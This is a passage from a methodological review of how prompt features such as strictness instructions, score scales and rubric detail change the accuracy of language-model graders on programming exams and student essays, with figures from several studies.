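The change would still matter to students. GPT-5.5 marked essays 1.65 points below the human average with the neutral preamble and 4.25 points below with the strict one. Its error rose from slightly below the disagreement between two humans to well above it.

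The contrast between open and closed models is partly between older and newer models, since most of the open-weight models date from 2024 or 2025 and most of the closed ones are newer. But age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the error of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from 2026, rose from 4.29 to 10.10 on a subset of 114 students.

### The same preamble on a second exam

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the experiment on a machine-learning exam from another course, with 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points. The two human marks differed by 5.13 points on average, so the limit of the usable range rose in proportion, to 15.7 points. The strict preamble increased the error of ten open-weight models, pushing four of them past the limit, and reduced the error of the other seven.

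| Model | First exam, neutral | First exam, strict | Second exam, neutral | Second exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 | 4.57 | 13.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |

Severity bias (the average difference between model and human scores) explains the improvements. With the neutral preamble, Qwen3-Coder-30B marked 2.7 points below the human average on the first exam and 10.4 points above it on the second. The strict preamble lowered its average mark by about 12 points on both exams, which left it almost 15 points too harsh on the first but cancelled most of the over-marking on the second.

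GPT-5.5 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its average mark fell by 2.6 points on each exam, but on the second exam it went from 1.2 points too high to 1.4 points too low, so the size of the error hardly changed.

With the neutral preamble, 15 of the 17 open-weight models over-marked the second exam, and the models that over-marked most tended to improve most with the strict preamble. The correlation between a model's initial bias and the change in its error was −0.73, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone zero. Telling Qwen3-Coder-30B to grade strictly reduced its error on the second exam but more than tripled it on the first, so a teacher who tried the instruction only on the second exam could conclude that it makes the model a better grader.

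The effect of a lenient preamble also varied by exam. It reduced GPT-5.4's error from 4.69 to 2.69 on the first exam, where the model had been too harsh, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second.

### Three failure patterns

Models with similar errors can fail in very different ways. On the first exam, Gemma-3-27B had an error of 11.55 with the strict preamble and GLM-4-32B had 9.66. Yet Gemma gave no student a zero on question 1, while GLM gave 273 of the 570 students a zero. Habibullah and colleagues therefore looked at students with a zero on question 1 and checked how many of them still received points on question 2. They did this for the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models, and found three patterns:

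- **Blanket zeroing** (five models): students with a zero on question 1 nearly always got a zero on question 2 as well.
- **Selective zeroing** (five models): many students got a zero on question 1, but between 51% and 77% of them received points on question 2.
- **Uniform severity** (nine models, including five that stayed in the usable range): zeros were rare, and marks were lower throughout.

Adding points to every mark would correct much of the uniform severity, but it would not separate good answers from bad ones where both received zero.

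Selective zeroing may result from conflicting instructions, since the strict preamble forbids partial credit for code that does not run, while the breakdown of points includes it. According to this conflicting-instructions hypothesis, the model follows one instruction when it fills in the score and the other when it writes its reasons. In one case, both human graders gave an answer 12 points out of 12 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave it 0, but the model's explanation described most of the tasks as correct and listed credit that added up to 10 points. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two models with this pattern and found that 20% of one model's explanations for zero-scored answers listed partial credit, as did 43% of the other's.

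When Habibullah and colleagues removed the breakdown from the strict prompt on the first exam, the error went up for all five models tested, by between 0.15 and 6.42 points. If the conflict had caused the zeros, the error should have gone down. Removing the breakdown from the neutral prompt changed the error by at most 0.85 points, so shortening the prompt does not explain the increase alone. On the second exam, removing the breakdown from the strict prompt made two of the models much worse and left the other three almost unchanged.

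This counts against the hypothesis but does not refute it. The rubric stayed in the prompt and still called for partial credit, so the conflict was weaker but still present. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the breakdown may have kept scores up by giving the model a list of small numbers to add. Their data cannot separate the two possibilities. Neither would account for all the failures, because the score contradicts the model's explanation only in selective zeroing.

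### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to delete the rules about credit. Habibullah and colleagues also tested whether a more elaborate procedure could bring models back into the usable range while keeping the strict preamble. They used the first 100 students and four of the 14 models that the preamble had pushed out of that range. Asking for a separate mark on every row of the rubric worked only for GLM-4-32B. Llama-3.1-8B now gave a zero on every row instead of on every question.

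In another procedure, the model graded each answer once with the strict preamble and once with the neutral one, and a third call settled any differences. Two models recovered completely, but only to roughly the accuracy they had with the neutral prompt alone, and the procedure took three times as many calls. The other two also returned to about their accuracy with the neutral prompt, which for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was already close to the limit.

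Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 answers from both exams, with the average of the two human marks as the target. They then tested the models on answers from 322 students whose work was not used in training.

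Training reduced the average error with the neutral preamble from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. It also made the models almost insensitive to the harsh preambles. Before training, the strict preamble raised the error of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, its error was 1.89 with the neutral preamble and 1.85 with the strict one. None of the three harsh preambles now raised the error of any of the five models by more than 0.32 points on either exam. A lenient preamble still had some influence, and raised one model's error by 1.81 points on the second exam.

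The trained models seem to have learned their standard from the human marks rather than the preamble. This makes them stable, but a teacher can no longer get stricter marks by asking for them. The method also needs a large supply of human-marked work. Training on one exam helped with the other, though less than training on both, and both exams came from the same university.

### What a strictness instruction would do to essay scores

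Essay prompts can contain rules similar to a ban on partial credit for code that does not run, though essay grading has no exact equivalent. One example is the instruction in the ETS prompt to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate an English teacher. Zeros are not possible on a scale that starts at 1.

The effect of a strictness instruction depends on the grader's existing bias, which varies between models in essay scoring too. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) used the same prompt to have 18 open-weight models score 1,000 argumentative essays by American students on a scale of 1 to 6. The average bias ranged from −0.49 for gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A mild strictness instruction might help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it would make gpt-oss-20b worse.

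All 18 models compressed the scale. Essays that human raters had scored 1 received 2.15 on average, and essays they had scored 6 received 4.00. Lowering every score would therefore be a crude correction, even for a generous model. It would bring the scores closer to the human ones on the weakest essays but move them further away on the strongest.

A teacher also can't assume that an instruction tuned for one model will suit another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 models on 977 Brazilian practice essays. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. With a paraphrased rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably on a set of English essays (0.56).

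### Changing the score scale

Changing the score scale seems less likely to affect a grader's judgment than telling it to be strict, since the grader is still judging the same quality. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested whether models' judgments stay the same when the scale changes. Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. None of these texts are student essays.

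Each model rated every text on 16 scales, which combined different formats, ranges and signs. The format allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range. The range had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points and was either unsigned, as in 1 to 5, or signed, as in −2 to +2. Jo and colleagues isolated each feature by comparing pairs of scales that differed only in that feature.

Scores on different scales need a common unit before anyone can compare them. For a score r on a scale from a to b, the normalised score is

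z = (r − a) / (b − a)

so the bottom of every scale becomes 0 and the top becomes 1. Jo and colleagues then used two measures. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's normalised scores on the two scales. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that move to a different category when the normalised scale is divided into equal thirds (low, middle and high).

Suppose a text gets a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 and a 6 on a scale of 0 to 10. The normalised scores are 0.75 and 0.60, a drop of 0.15 that moves the text from the high category to the middle one. With a 7 on the longer scale, the score would have dropped by only 0.05 and the text would have stayed in the high category.

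| Feature changed | Example | Average shift in normalised score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Whole numbers from 1 to 5, or any number from 1 to 5 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 1 to 5, or 0 to 10 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 1 to 5, or −2 to +2 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this movement is unavoidable rounding. On a three-point scale of whole numbers, the only possible normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's finer judgements were spread evenly, rounding them to these values would move them by 0.125 on average. The observed shift between formats on three-point scales was 0.146, so rounding could account for most of it. On 21-point scales, rounding would produce a shift of only about 0.013, well below the observed 0.078.

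Repeat noise probably explains another part, since the measures do not subtract it and the three open-weight models ran at a temperature of 1.0. In the range comparison, the short unsigned scales start at 1 and the long ones at 0, so going from 1–5 to 0–10 changes the lowest number as well as the number of points.

The effect depended on what the models were rating. Between 8% and 10% of film reviews changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 29% to 40% of the toxicity ratings. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, unlike sentiment and political leaning, which have two opposite ends. On signed scales, the models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although 0 was the midpoint and the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. When decimals were allowed, the models put about half of the comments in the high category on signed scales, and between 12% and 22% on unsigned ones.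 People also read meaning into the numbers on a scale. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

Adding a rubric did not help. The rubric listed several aspects of each quality, and the model had to rate every aspect before giving an overall score. Both measures stayed within 0.007 of their values without a rubric, whichever feature changed. This suggests that the problem is less that the criteria are vague than how a model converts a judgement into a number. More reasoning made only a small difference.

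### From rating scales to essays

On an essay scale of 1 to 6, a normalised shift of 0.10 is half a point. Essays may not shift that much, but tests on other kinds of writing also show that the scale affects scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), the normalised result on WritingBench, a benchmark of AI-written texts, was 89.9 out of 100 on a 0–5 scale, 84.5 on a 0–10 scale and 85.9 on a 0–100 scale.

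A shift like this does not show which scale is most accurate. To compare scales, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included chatbot replies, summaries and pairs of sentences, but no student essays. The average human and average model ratings agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. All three scales allowed decimals, so the difference did not come from having fewer possible answers. However, the best scale varied by type of item, and each type had only 25 items.

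Essay scales rarely include negative numbers, so the problem with signed scales seldom arises, but changes of range and format are common. A teacher may ask for a percentage and convert it to a grade, or compare a model's scores from 0 to 10 with human scores from 1 to 6. Converting such scores to z-scores puts them in the same unit, but it does not recover the scores the model would have given on the other scale. It is safer to have the model use the same scale as the human raters.

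The finding about rubrics may not carry over to essays as directly. The rubrics of Jo and colleagues described evidence for the low, middle and high ends of each quality. A typical holistic essay rubric describes every score level, which gives the model a reason to choose a 4 over a 3. That could make essay scores depend less on the numbers, but only while the numbers and descriptions match. If a teacher changes the scale from 1 to 6 to 0 to 100 but keeps the six descriptions, most scores no longer have a description.

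## A factorial experiment on which part of the prompt matters

Most grading prompts have several parts, and to improve one, you need to know which part to work on. The obvious method is to start with a short prompt, add one part at a time and measure the accuracy each time. In *Empirical Study of Large Language Models as Automated Essay Scoring Tools*, Xia, Mao and Zheng (2024) built prompts for ChatGPT from four parts of the official TOEFL guide: the task description, the scoring criteria, sample essays and raters' comments on them. They began with general instructions and then refined them.

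This method tests each part only in combination with the parts already in the prompt. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes the same problem in a well-known study of therapy for depression. Some patients received only behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more rewarding things. Others also worked on their negative thoughts, and the rest worked on their deeper beliefs as well. These were three of the eight possible combinations of the components. The groups did about equally well, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation is enough. But every patient had received it, so the study could not show what it contributed or what the work on negative thoughts would achieve alone.

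A factorial, or crossed, design uses all eight combinations. The effect of a component is the average result of the four combinations that include it minus the average of the four that don't. The design can also reveal interactions, where the effect of one component depends on whether another is present. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) applies this design to eight model graders, which combine two model sizes, two temperatures and two prompt styles.

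### Twenty-seven prompts for each model

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, a June 2026 conference paper by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, varied three features of a grading prompt. Each feature had three versions, and using every combination gave 27 prompts.

| Feature | Plain version | Middle version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | No rubric | One line on each degree class, plus the names of the criteria | The university's full rubric |
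| Grade distribution | No information | The share of previously marked work in each degree class | The same shares, plus a warning that language models bunch their marks in the middle |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then combine the judgements into one mark | Choose a degree class, weigh the evidence for and against it, then choose a mark within it |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each used all 27 prompts to mark 153 pieces of undergraduate psychology work from three UK universities. Marks run from 0 to 100, and 70 or more is a First. The classes below it (upper second, lower second and Third) each cover ten marks.

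The June paper reports a sample of about 50 essays per university. Corsi and colleagues' October 2026 follow-up gives the exact numbers as 27 from Cambridge, 92 from Manchester Metropolitan University and 34 from Nottingham. The Cambridge texts were all exam essays, while a quarter of those from Manchester were research reports.

The published wording of the fullest prompts tells the models to work out justifications internally before giving the mark and to leave them out of the reply, so the scoring strategies do not test chain-of-thought. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's news summary of the project, describes these prompts simply as asking for justifications before the mark.

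The October paper lists the error of every prompt, and the figures for Gemini show how misleading it can be to add parts one at a time. With the plain version of every feature, its root mean square error (RMSE) was 9.84 marks. With the full rubric, the grade distribution and criterion-by-criterion marking, it was 9.89. The effect of each part depends on the order in which a researcher adds them:

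| Part added | Change in RMSE: rubric, then distribution, then criterion-by-criterion marking | Change in RMSE: distribution, then criterion-by-criterion marking, then rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | +2.02 | +1.31 |
| Grade distribution | −0.08 | −1.12 |
| Criterion-by-criterion marking | −1.89 | −0.14 |

A researcher who started with the rubric would conclude that the grade distribution is useless and that marking criterion by criterion helps a lot, while one who started with the distribution would conclude the opposite.

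### Shares of variance and effects in marks

For each model, the June paper calculates the RMSE of each of the 27 prompts, then how much of the variation in RMSE is due to each of the three features. The table gives the shares that the paper reports as significant, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the size of each effect in marks, calculated from the scoring errors reported in the October paper. It compares the best and worst versions of each feature, averaging the errors over the nine prompts that contain each version.

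| Model | Feature | Share of variance among prompts | Difference in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rubric detail | Not significant | 0.13 |
| Claude | Grade distribution | 24% (3 to 48) | 0.40 |
| Claude | Scoring strategy | 32% (6 to 56) | 0.44 |
| GPT | Rubric detail | Not significant | 0.11 |
| GPT | Grade distribution | Not significant | 0.13 |
| GPT | Scoring strategy | 35% (8 to 60) | 0.28 |
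| Gemini | Rubric detail | 57% (29 to 78) | 1.53 |
| Gemini | Grade distribution | Not significant | 0.61 |
| Gemini | Scoring strategy | Not significant | 0.57 |

Corsi and colleagues conclude that each model is sensitive to different parts of the prompt, so no single way of writing prompts suits them all. However, the intervals are very wide, and a feature's share of the variance doesn't show how large the total variance was. Across the 27 prompts, GPT's RMSE ranged only from 8.76 to 9.47, while Gemini's ranged from 8.58 to 11.86. Scoring strategy therefore made twice as much difference to Gemini's error as to GPT's, even though its effect was significant only for GPT. The rubric affected Gemini's error so much that the other features account for only small shares of the variance.

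The October paper tests the same features on the errors for individual assignments, with a stricter correction for chance findings. The effect of strategy on GPT is no longer significant, and the grade distribution affects Gemini as well as Claude. Telling the models what share of work received each class reduced the mean absolute error by 0.46 marks for Claude and 0.48 for Gemini.

The follow-up also tests directly whether a feature's effect differs between models, which is better evidence than a list of significant and non-significant results. The effects of rubric detail and strategy differ between models, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the effect of the grade distribution does.

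Variance shares also don't show which version is better. Compared with no rubric, the full rubric increased Gemini's mean absolute error by 1.26 marks and barely changed the other two models' errors. Criterion-by-criterion marking was on average the best strategy for GPT and Gemini but the worst for Claude, which did best when it chose a degree class first. The warning about bunched marks didn't help any of the models. All three already marked too low on average, and the warning pushed Claude's and GPT's marks even lower.

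The June paper found no significant interactions, but 27 numbers per model are too few to rule them out. The October analysis found one between rubric detail and strategy for Gemini, which helps explain why the order of adding parts mattered so much. With the full rubric, Gemini's average RMSE fell from 11.60 with direct marking to 10.49 with criterion-by-criterion marking. Without a rubric, the two strategies were almost equal, at 9.20 and 9.17.

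### The best and worst prompts against the mean mark

To judge how much these differences matter in practice, the June paper compares the models with a baseline that gives every essay its university's average mark. This baseline's RMSE equals the standard deviation of the human marks. The paper doesn't name the universities, but its figures match those in the follow-up.

| University | Lowest RMSE | Highest RMSE | Mean-mark baseline |
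|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 5.84 (Gemini: full rubric, distribution with warning, direct) | 10.94 (Claude: no rubric, no distribution, direct) | 6.95 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 9.74 (GPT: full rubric, no distribution, class first) | 13.89 (Gemini: full rubric, distribution, direct) | 11.44 |
| Nottingham | 6.40 (Gemini: no rubric, distribution with warning, direct) | 10.19 (Claude: no rubric, no distribution, criterion by criterion) | 7.02 |

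At Cambridge, the best combination put 74% of the essays in the same degree class as the human markers did, and the worst did so for 48%. The June paper presents such gaps as the effect of the prompt, but in every row the best and worst results come from different models. Claude's best prompt at Cambridge had an RMSE of 8.17, so changing Claude's prompt accounts for about 2.8 marks of the 5.1-mark gap, and switching from Claude to Gemini accounts for the other 2.3. No prompt brought Claude's RMSE below the baseline at Cambridge. At Manchester Metropolitan, the gap comes almost entirely from the prompt, because Gemini's best prompt had an RMSE of about 9.6.

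Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are also larger than they would be on new essays, because they picked the highest and lowest results using the same essays on which they measured the gaps. With three models and 27 prompts each, the table shows the highest and lowest of 81 results, and at Cambridge each result rests on only 27 essays, so the lowest is bound to be partly due to luck. Even in the largest sample, Manchester Metropolitan, a small change in the data can change which prompt comes out best. The October figures leave out five of the 92 assignments there, and GPT's best prompt now has no rubric and marks criterion by criterion.

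Factorial experiments are not meant for picking the best condition in this way. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the protocol for a trial with 16 combinations of therapy components, states that the purpose is to estimate each component's effect from all the conditions, not to compare the conditions with one another.

The June paper goes further and argues that a prompt with an error above the baseline removes the information in the essays completely. That does not follow. With r (correlation), S and T (model and human spread) and d (severity bias) as in the formula for QWK,

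RMSE² = d² + S² + T² − 2rST

The baseline's RMSE is T, so a grader has a lower RMSE only if d² + S² is smaller than 2rST. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of 7, and a model's marks have a standard deviation of 5, correlate with the human marks at 0.6 and are 6 marks too low on average. The model's RMSE is 8.2, which is worse than the baseline. Adding 6 marks to every essay lowers it to 5.7, which is better than the baseline, so the original marks already contained useful information about the human marks. Harshness may explain part of the poor results for Claude, which was also the harshest of the three models on later essays.

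The prompt with the lowest RMSE is not always the best choice, because choosing by RMSE can reward score compression. For a given correlation r, the formula gives the lowest RMSE when S equals r times T. If the correlation is 0.5, RMSE is lowest when the model's marks have half the spread of the human marks.

### One student's mark and a cohort's error

For individual essays, the June paper reports much smaller percentages. The three features together explain 2.0% of the variance for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. These figures are compatible with shares such as 57% because they are percentages of different totals. The 57% is a share of the variation among prompts only, because calculating one RMSE per prompt averages over the essays. The total in the essay-level analysis also includes variation from essay to essay, which is much larger than the effect of the prompt.

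Suppose a model marks essays 3 points too low on average with one prompt and 6 points too low with another. With each prompt, the errors for individual essays have a standard deviation of 8. The RMSE is then 8.5 with the first prompt and 10.0 with the second. The choice of prompt explains all of the difference between the two RMSEs but only about 3% of the variance in the individual errors.

Shifts of only 2 or 3 marks per essay cannot produce the 4- or 5-mark gaps in RMSE, although Corsi and colleagues suggest that they add up across a cohort. RMSE is a kind of average, so it does not grow with the number of essays. If no essay's mark changes by more than 3, the RMSE cannot change by more than 3.

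Gemini's best and worst prompts differed by 3.3 marks in RMSE on the full set of assignments. By the same arithmetic, the marks Gemini gave to the same piece of work under those two prompts must have differed by at least 3.3 on average (again as a root mean square). That is about one step on the scales these universities use, which allow only 62, 65 and 68 in the 60s, and one step up from a 68 is a First.

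Marks can still change when the gap in RMSE is small. Adding the grade distribution lowered GPT's marks by 0.90 on average but changed its mean absolute error by only 0.01. The essay-level percentages can also leave out changes, because they include only the effects that essays share, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The average shift matters to a university that compares cohorts, but a student near a class boundary is affected by any change in their own mark. Neither the 57% nor the 2% shows how large these individual changes are. Measuring them would take an analysis of variance components, with a separate figure for how individual essays respond to a prompt.

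### Results on the reserved essays

In June, the team had set aside 611 essays for a later test. The October paper reports results for 608 of them, but only for the prompt that gave each model its lowest RMSE on the 153 calibration assignments. None of the three chosen prompts contains the full rubric. The table compares their RMSE with the standard deviation of the human marks, which is the RMSE of giving everyone the average mark.

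| University | Assignments | Mean-mark baseline | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

Seven of the nine combinations beat the baseline, though by no more than 0.6 marks at Manchester Metropolitan. These were new essays but not necessarily by new students. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the project's own report, says that 125 volunteers supplied all 761 assignments, about six each, and that the researchers divided the assignments at random within each university.

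The study did not use the poor prompts or the plainest prompt to mark the reserved essays. The gap between the best and worst prompts is therefore untested on new essays, and it is unknown whether choosing among 27 prompts produced better marks than simply asking for a mark.

The June paper also concludes that each university needs its own prompt, but the follow-up weakens the evidence for this. The prompt chosen for Gemini ranked 18th out of 27 on the Cambridge calibration essays, where Gemini's best prompt included the full rubric, even though the rubric worsened its performance overall. Correlations between the universities' prompt rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. Corsi and colleagues now say that, with so few essays per university, the best prompt at each one may reflect sampling noise.

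## Short and detailed rubrics compared

Corsi and colleagues' factorial experiment tested a full rubric on only 153 assignments, but other studies have compared short and detailed rubrics on thousands of student essays. The comparison matters in practice because a detailed rubric takes expertise to write, and the model must reprocess all of it with every essay.

### A full rubric, a short one and none

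Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, a collection of test essays by non-native speakers of English. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all four. One prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, another contained Yoshida's own 78-word version with one line for each score, and the third had no rubric and only asked for a rating from 0 to 5.

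For Claude, GPT and Llama, either rubric gave a higher QWK than no rubric. The full rubric's extra 297 words raised QWK by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama, a difference that is statistically significant only because there were so many essays, and made no significant difference for GPT. Gemini's QWK was highest without a rubric and fell as the detail increased, because its scores rose and moved away from the experts' scores. Yoshida suggests that the length of the prompt may have been the problem, but the results don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

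The scale may have amplified Gemini's leniency. The expert scores in TOEFL11 have only three levels, so Yoshida counted a model's score of 3 as medium, anything lower as low and anything higher as high. A rubric that leads a model to give 4s instead of 3s therefore moves those essays from medium to high, while giving 5s instead of 4s doesn't change QWK.

All three prompts opened by telling the model to base its rating on "the rubric below", even the one without a rubric. This may have slightly lowered the models' agreement under that prompt, so the benefit of a rubric could be smaller than it looks.

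The short rubric added far fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to the prompt than the full one did. For Claude, the average prompt, including the essay, was 533 tokens without a rubric, 665 with the short one and 1,077 with the full one.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) followed up with newer models in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. They used 1,100 of the TOEFL11 essays and 179 answers to one essay question from ASAP.

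| Rubric | QWK on TOEFL11 | QWK on the ASAP question |
|---|---|---|
| Full official rubric | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Simplified rubric | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Score scale only | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The paper doesn't name the model behind these figures. On TOEFL11, the rubric made almost no difference. On the ASAP question, the simplified version did better by 0.07, but 179 essays are too few to be confident about that gap.

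Harada and colleagues then had models rewrite each rubric repeatedly, using 200 human-scored essays to find and correct their own scoring errors. Rewriting the one-sentence version raised QWK to 0.64 on TOEFL11 and 0.48 on the ASAP question. The rewritten rubrics gained explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Added detail can therefore help a great deal when it comes from comparing the model's scores with human ones, but not always, since rewriting the official TOEFL rubric lowered QWK from 0.58 to 0.56.

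### Trait names or full descriptions

Kucia and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with five open-weight models and about 39,700 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has one holistic score per essay, from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by English learners and have analytic scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, for six traits in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS. The short prompt gave the scale and, for ELLIPSE and DREsS, the names of the traits. The long prompt added the full rubric, which for ELLIPSE included a paragraph on each of five score levels for each trait.

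The table shows the QWK with the short prompt and then with the full descriptions. The ELLIPSE and DREsS figures are averages over the traits.

| Model | ASAP 2.0 (holistic) | ELLIPSE (six traits) | DREsS (three traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 → 0.601 | 0.321 → 0.235 | 0.414 → 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 → 0.592 | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.371 → 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 → 0.463 | 0.184 → 0.173 | 0.267 → 0.216 |
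| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 → 0.299 | 0.070 → 0.100 | 0.091 → 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 → 0.261 | 0.078 → 0.078 | 0.123 → 0.100 |

All five models did better with full descriptions on holistic scoring. For analytic scoring, Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better. This held for all five models on DREsS but only two on ELLIPSE, where two others did better with full descriptions and one did equally well with both. Short prompts did better in 7 of the 10 analytic comparisons, but in several of those both prompts gave very poor results.

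The holistic and analytic results are also hard to compare because the essay collections differ in their students, questions and scales, and the short prompts differ in content. The short holistic prompt contained no criteria, so the full rubric supplied all of them, whereas the short analytic prompts already named the traits and the full rubric added only what each score level means.

### Better judgement or a different severity

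In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the prompt with the higher QWK also had the smaller severity bias, and the fifteenth was the tie. The descriptions may therefore have changed little besides how severely the models scored.

For Llama 3.1 70B, Kucia and colleagues also report the spread of the scores, so we can check this by solving Uto's approximate formula for the correlation r. The table again lists the short prompt first and the full descriptions second.

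| Collection and trait | QWK | Severity bias | Correlation implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | 0.533 → 0.601 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.566 → 0.412 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.414 → 0.265 | −0.48 → −0.73 | 0.55 → 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.203 → 0.163 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DREsS, content | 0.391 → 0.407 | +0.18 → +0.02 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
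| DREsS, organisation | 0.393 → 0.362 | −0.24 → −0.40 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DREsS, language | 0.458 → 0.414 | −0.50 → −0.62 | 0.56 → 0.56 |

The correlations hardly differ between the short and full rubrics, except for syntax. Averaged over all six ELLIPSE traits, QWK fell from 0.321 to 0.235, but the implied correlation only fell from 0.51 to 0.50. On ASAP 2.0, where the full rubric seemed to help most, the model ranked the essays no better with it than with the short one. The full rubric removed most of the harshness in the model's scores and brought their spread closer to that of the human scores.

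The results on DREsS follow the same pattern as those for the strictness instructions that Habibullah and colleagues tested on programming exams. The full descriptions lowered the model's scores by 0.12 to 0.16 points on every trait. This reduced agreement on organisation and language, where the model was already too harsh, and raised it slightly on content, where it had been too generous. For grammar on ELLIPSE, however, QWK fell even though the bias became slightly smaller. It fell because the model's scores became more compressed, with their standard deviation dropping from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the human scores.

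These correlations are estimates from rounded averages, and the one for the short prompt on ASAP 2.0 is the least certain. That prompt asked for whole numbers, and 17.4% of the scores matched the human score exactly. If all the scores had been whole numbers, the other 82.6% would have been off by at least one point, and the mean absolute error would have been at least 0.83. The actual error was 0.73, so the model must have given some fractional scores. With the full rubric, exact matches rose to 47.1%, but part of that increase may only mean that the model gave whole numbers more often.

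If a rubric mainly changes how harshly a model scores, adding a constant to the scores can have much the same effect. On ASAP 2.0, adding 0.39 points to every score from the short prompt would raise its QWK to about 0.59, close to the full rubric's 0.60. For cohesion, removing the bias would bring both prompts to a QWK of about 0.58. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating this kind of correction from a small sample of human-scored essays.

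### Two studies of PERSUADE essays

PERSUADE 2.0 is a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Automated Essay Scoring*, Abujadallah, Saad and Abudalfa (2025) had five small open models score essays from it on a scale of 1 to 6, and concluded that a prompt with a rubric consistently works best. Their rubric prompt briefly explained each part of an argument, such as "Is the stance clear?" for the writer's position. The other two prompts only named the parts, and one of these first told the model to act as an experienced English teacher.

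| Measure (range over five models) | Criteria explained | Criteria named, teacher role | Criteria named, no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.37 to 0.86 | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.68 |

When the prompt explained the criteria, the correlation rose for four of the five models. But Cohen's kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for chance, fell to almost zero for all five. Compared with the plainest prompt, the mean absolute error fell for two models and rose for three. A grader that ranks essays well but uses the scale differently from the human raters could produce this pattern.

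However, the figures are too inconsistent to support that or any other reading. With the rubric, LLaMA 3.2 reportedly matched 60% of the scores exactly and had a mean absolute error of 1.00. The other 40% must then have been off by 2.5 points on average, so the RMSE must be at least 1.58, but the paper reports 1.14. It also doesn't state how many essays the models scored. Despite its emphatic conclusion, the study is therefore weak evidence for detailed rubrics.

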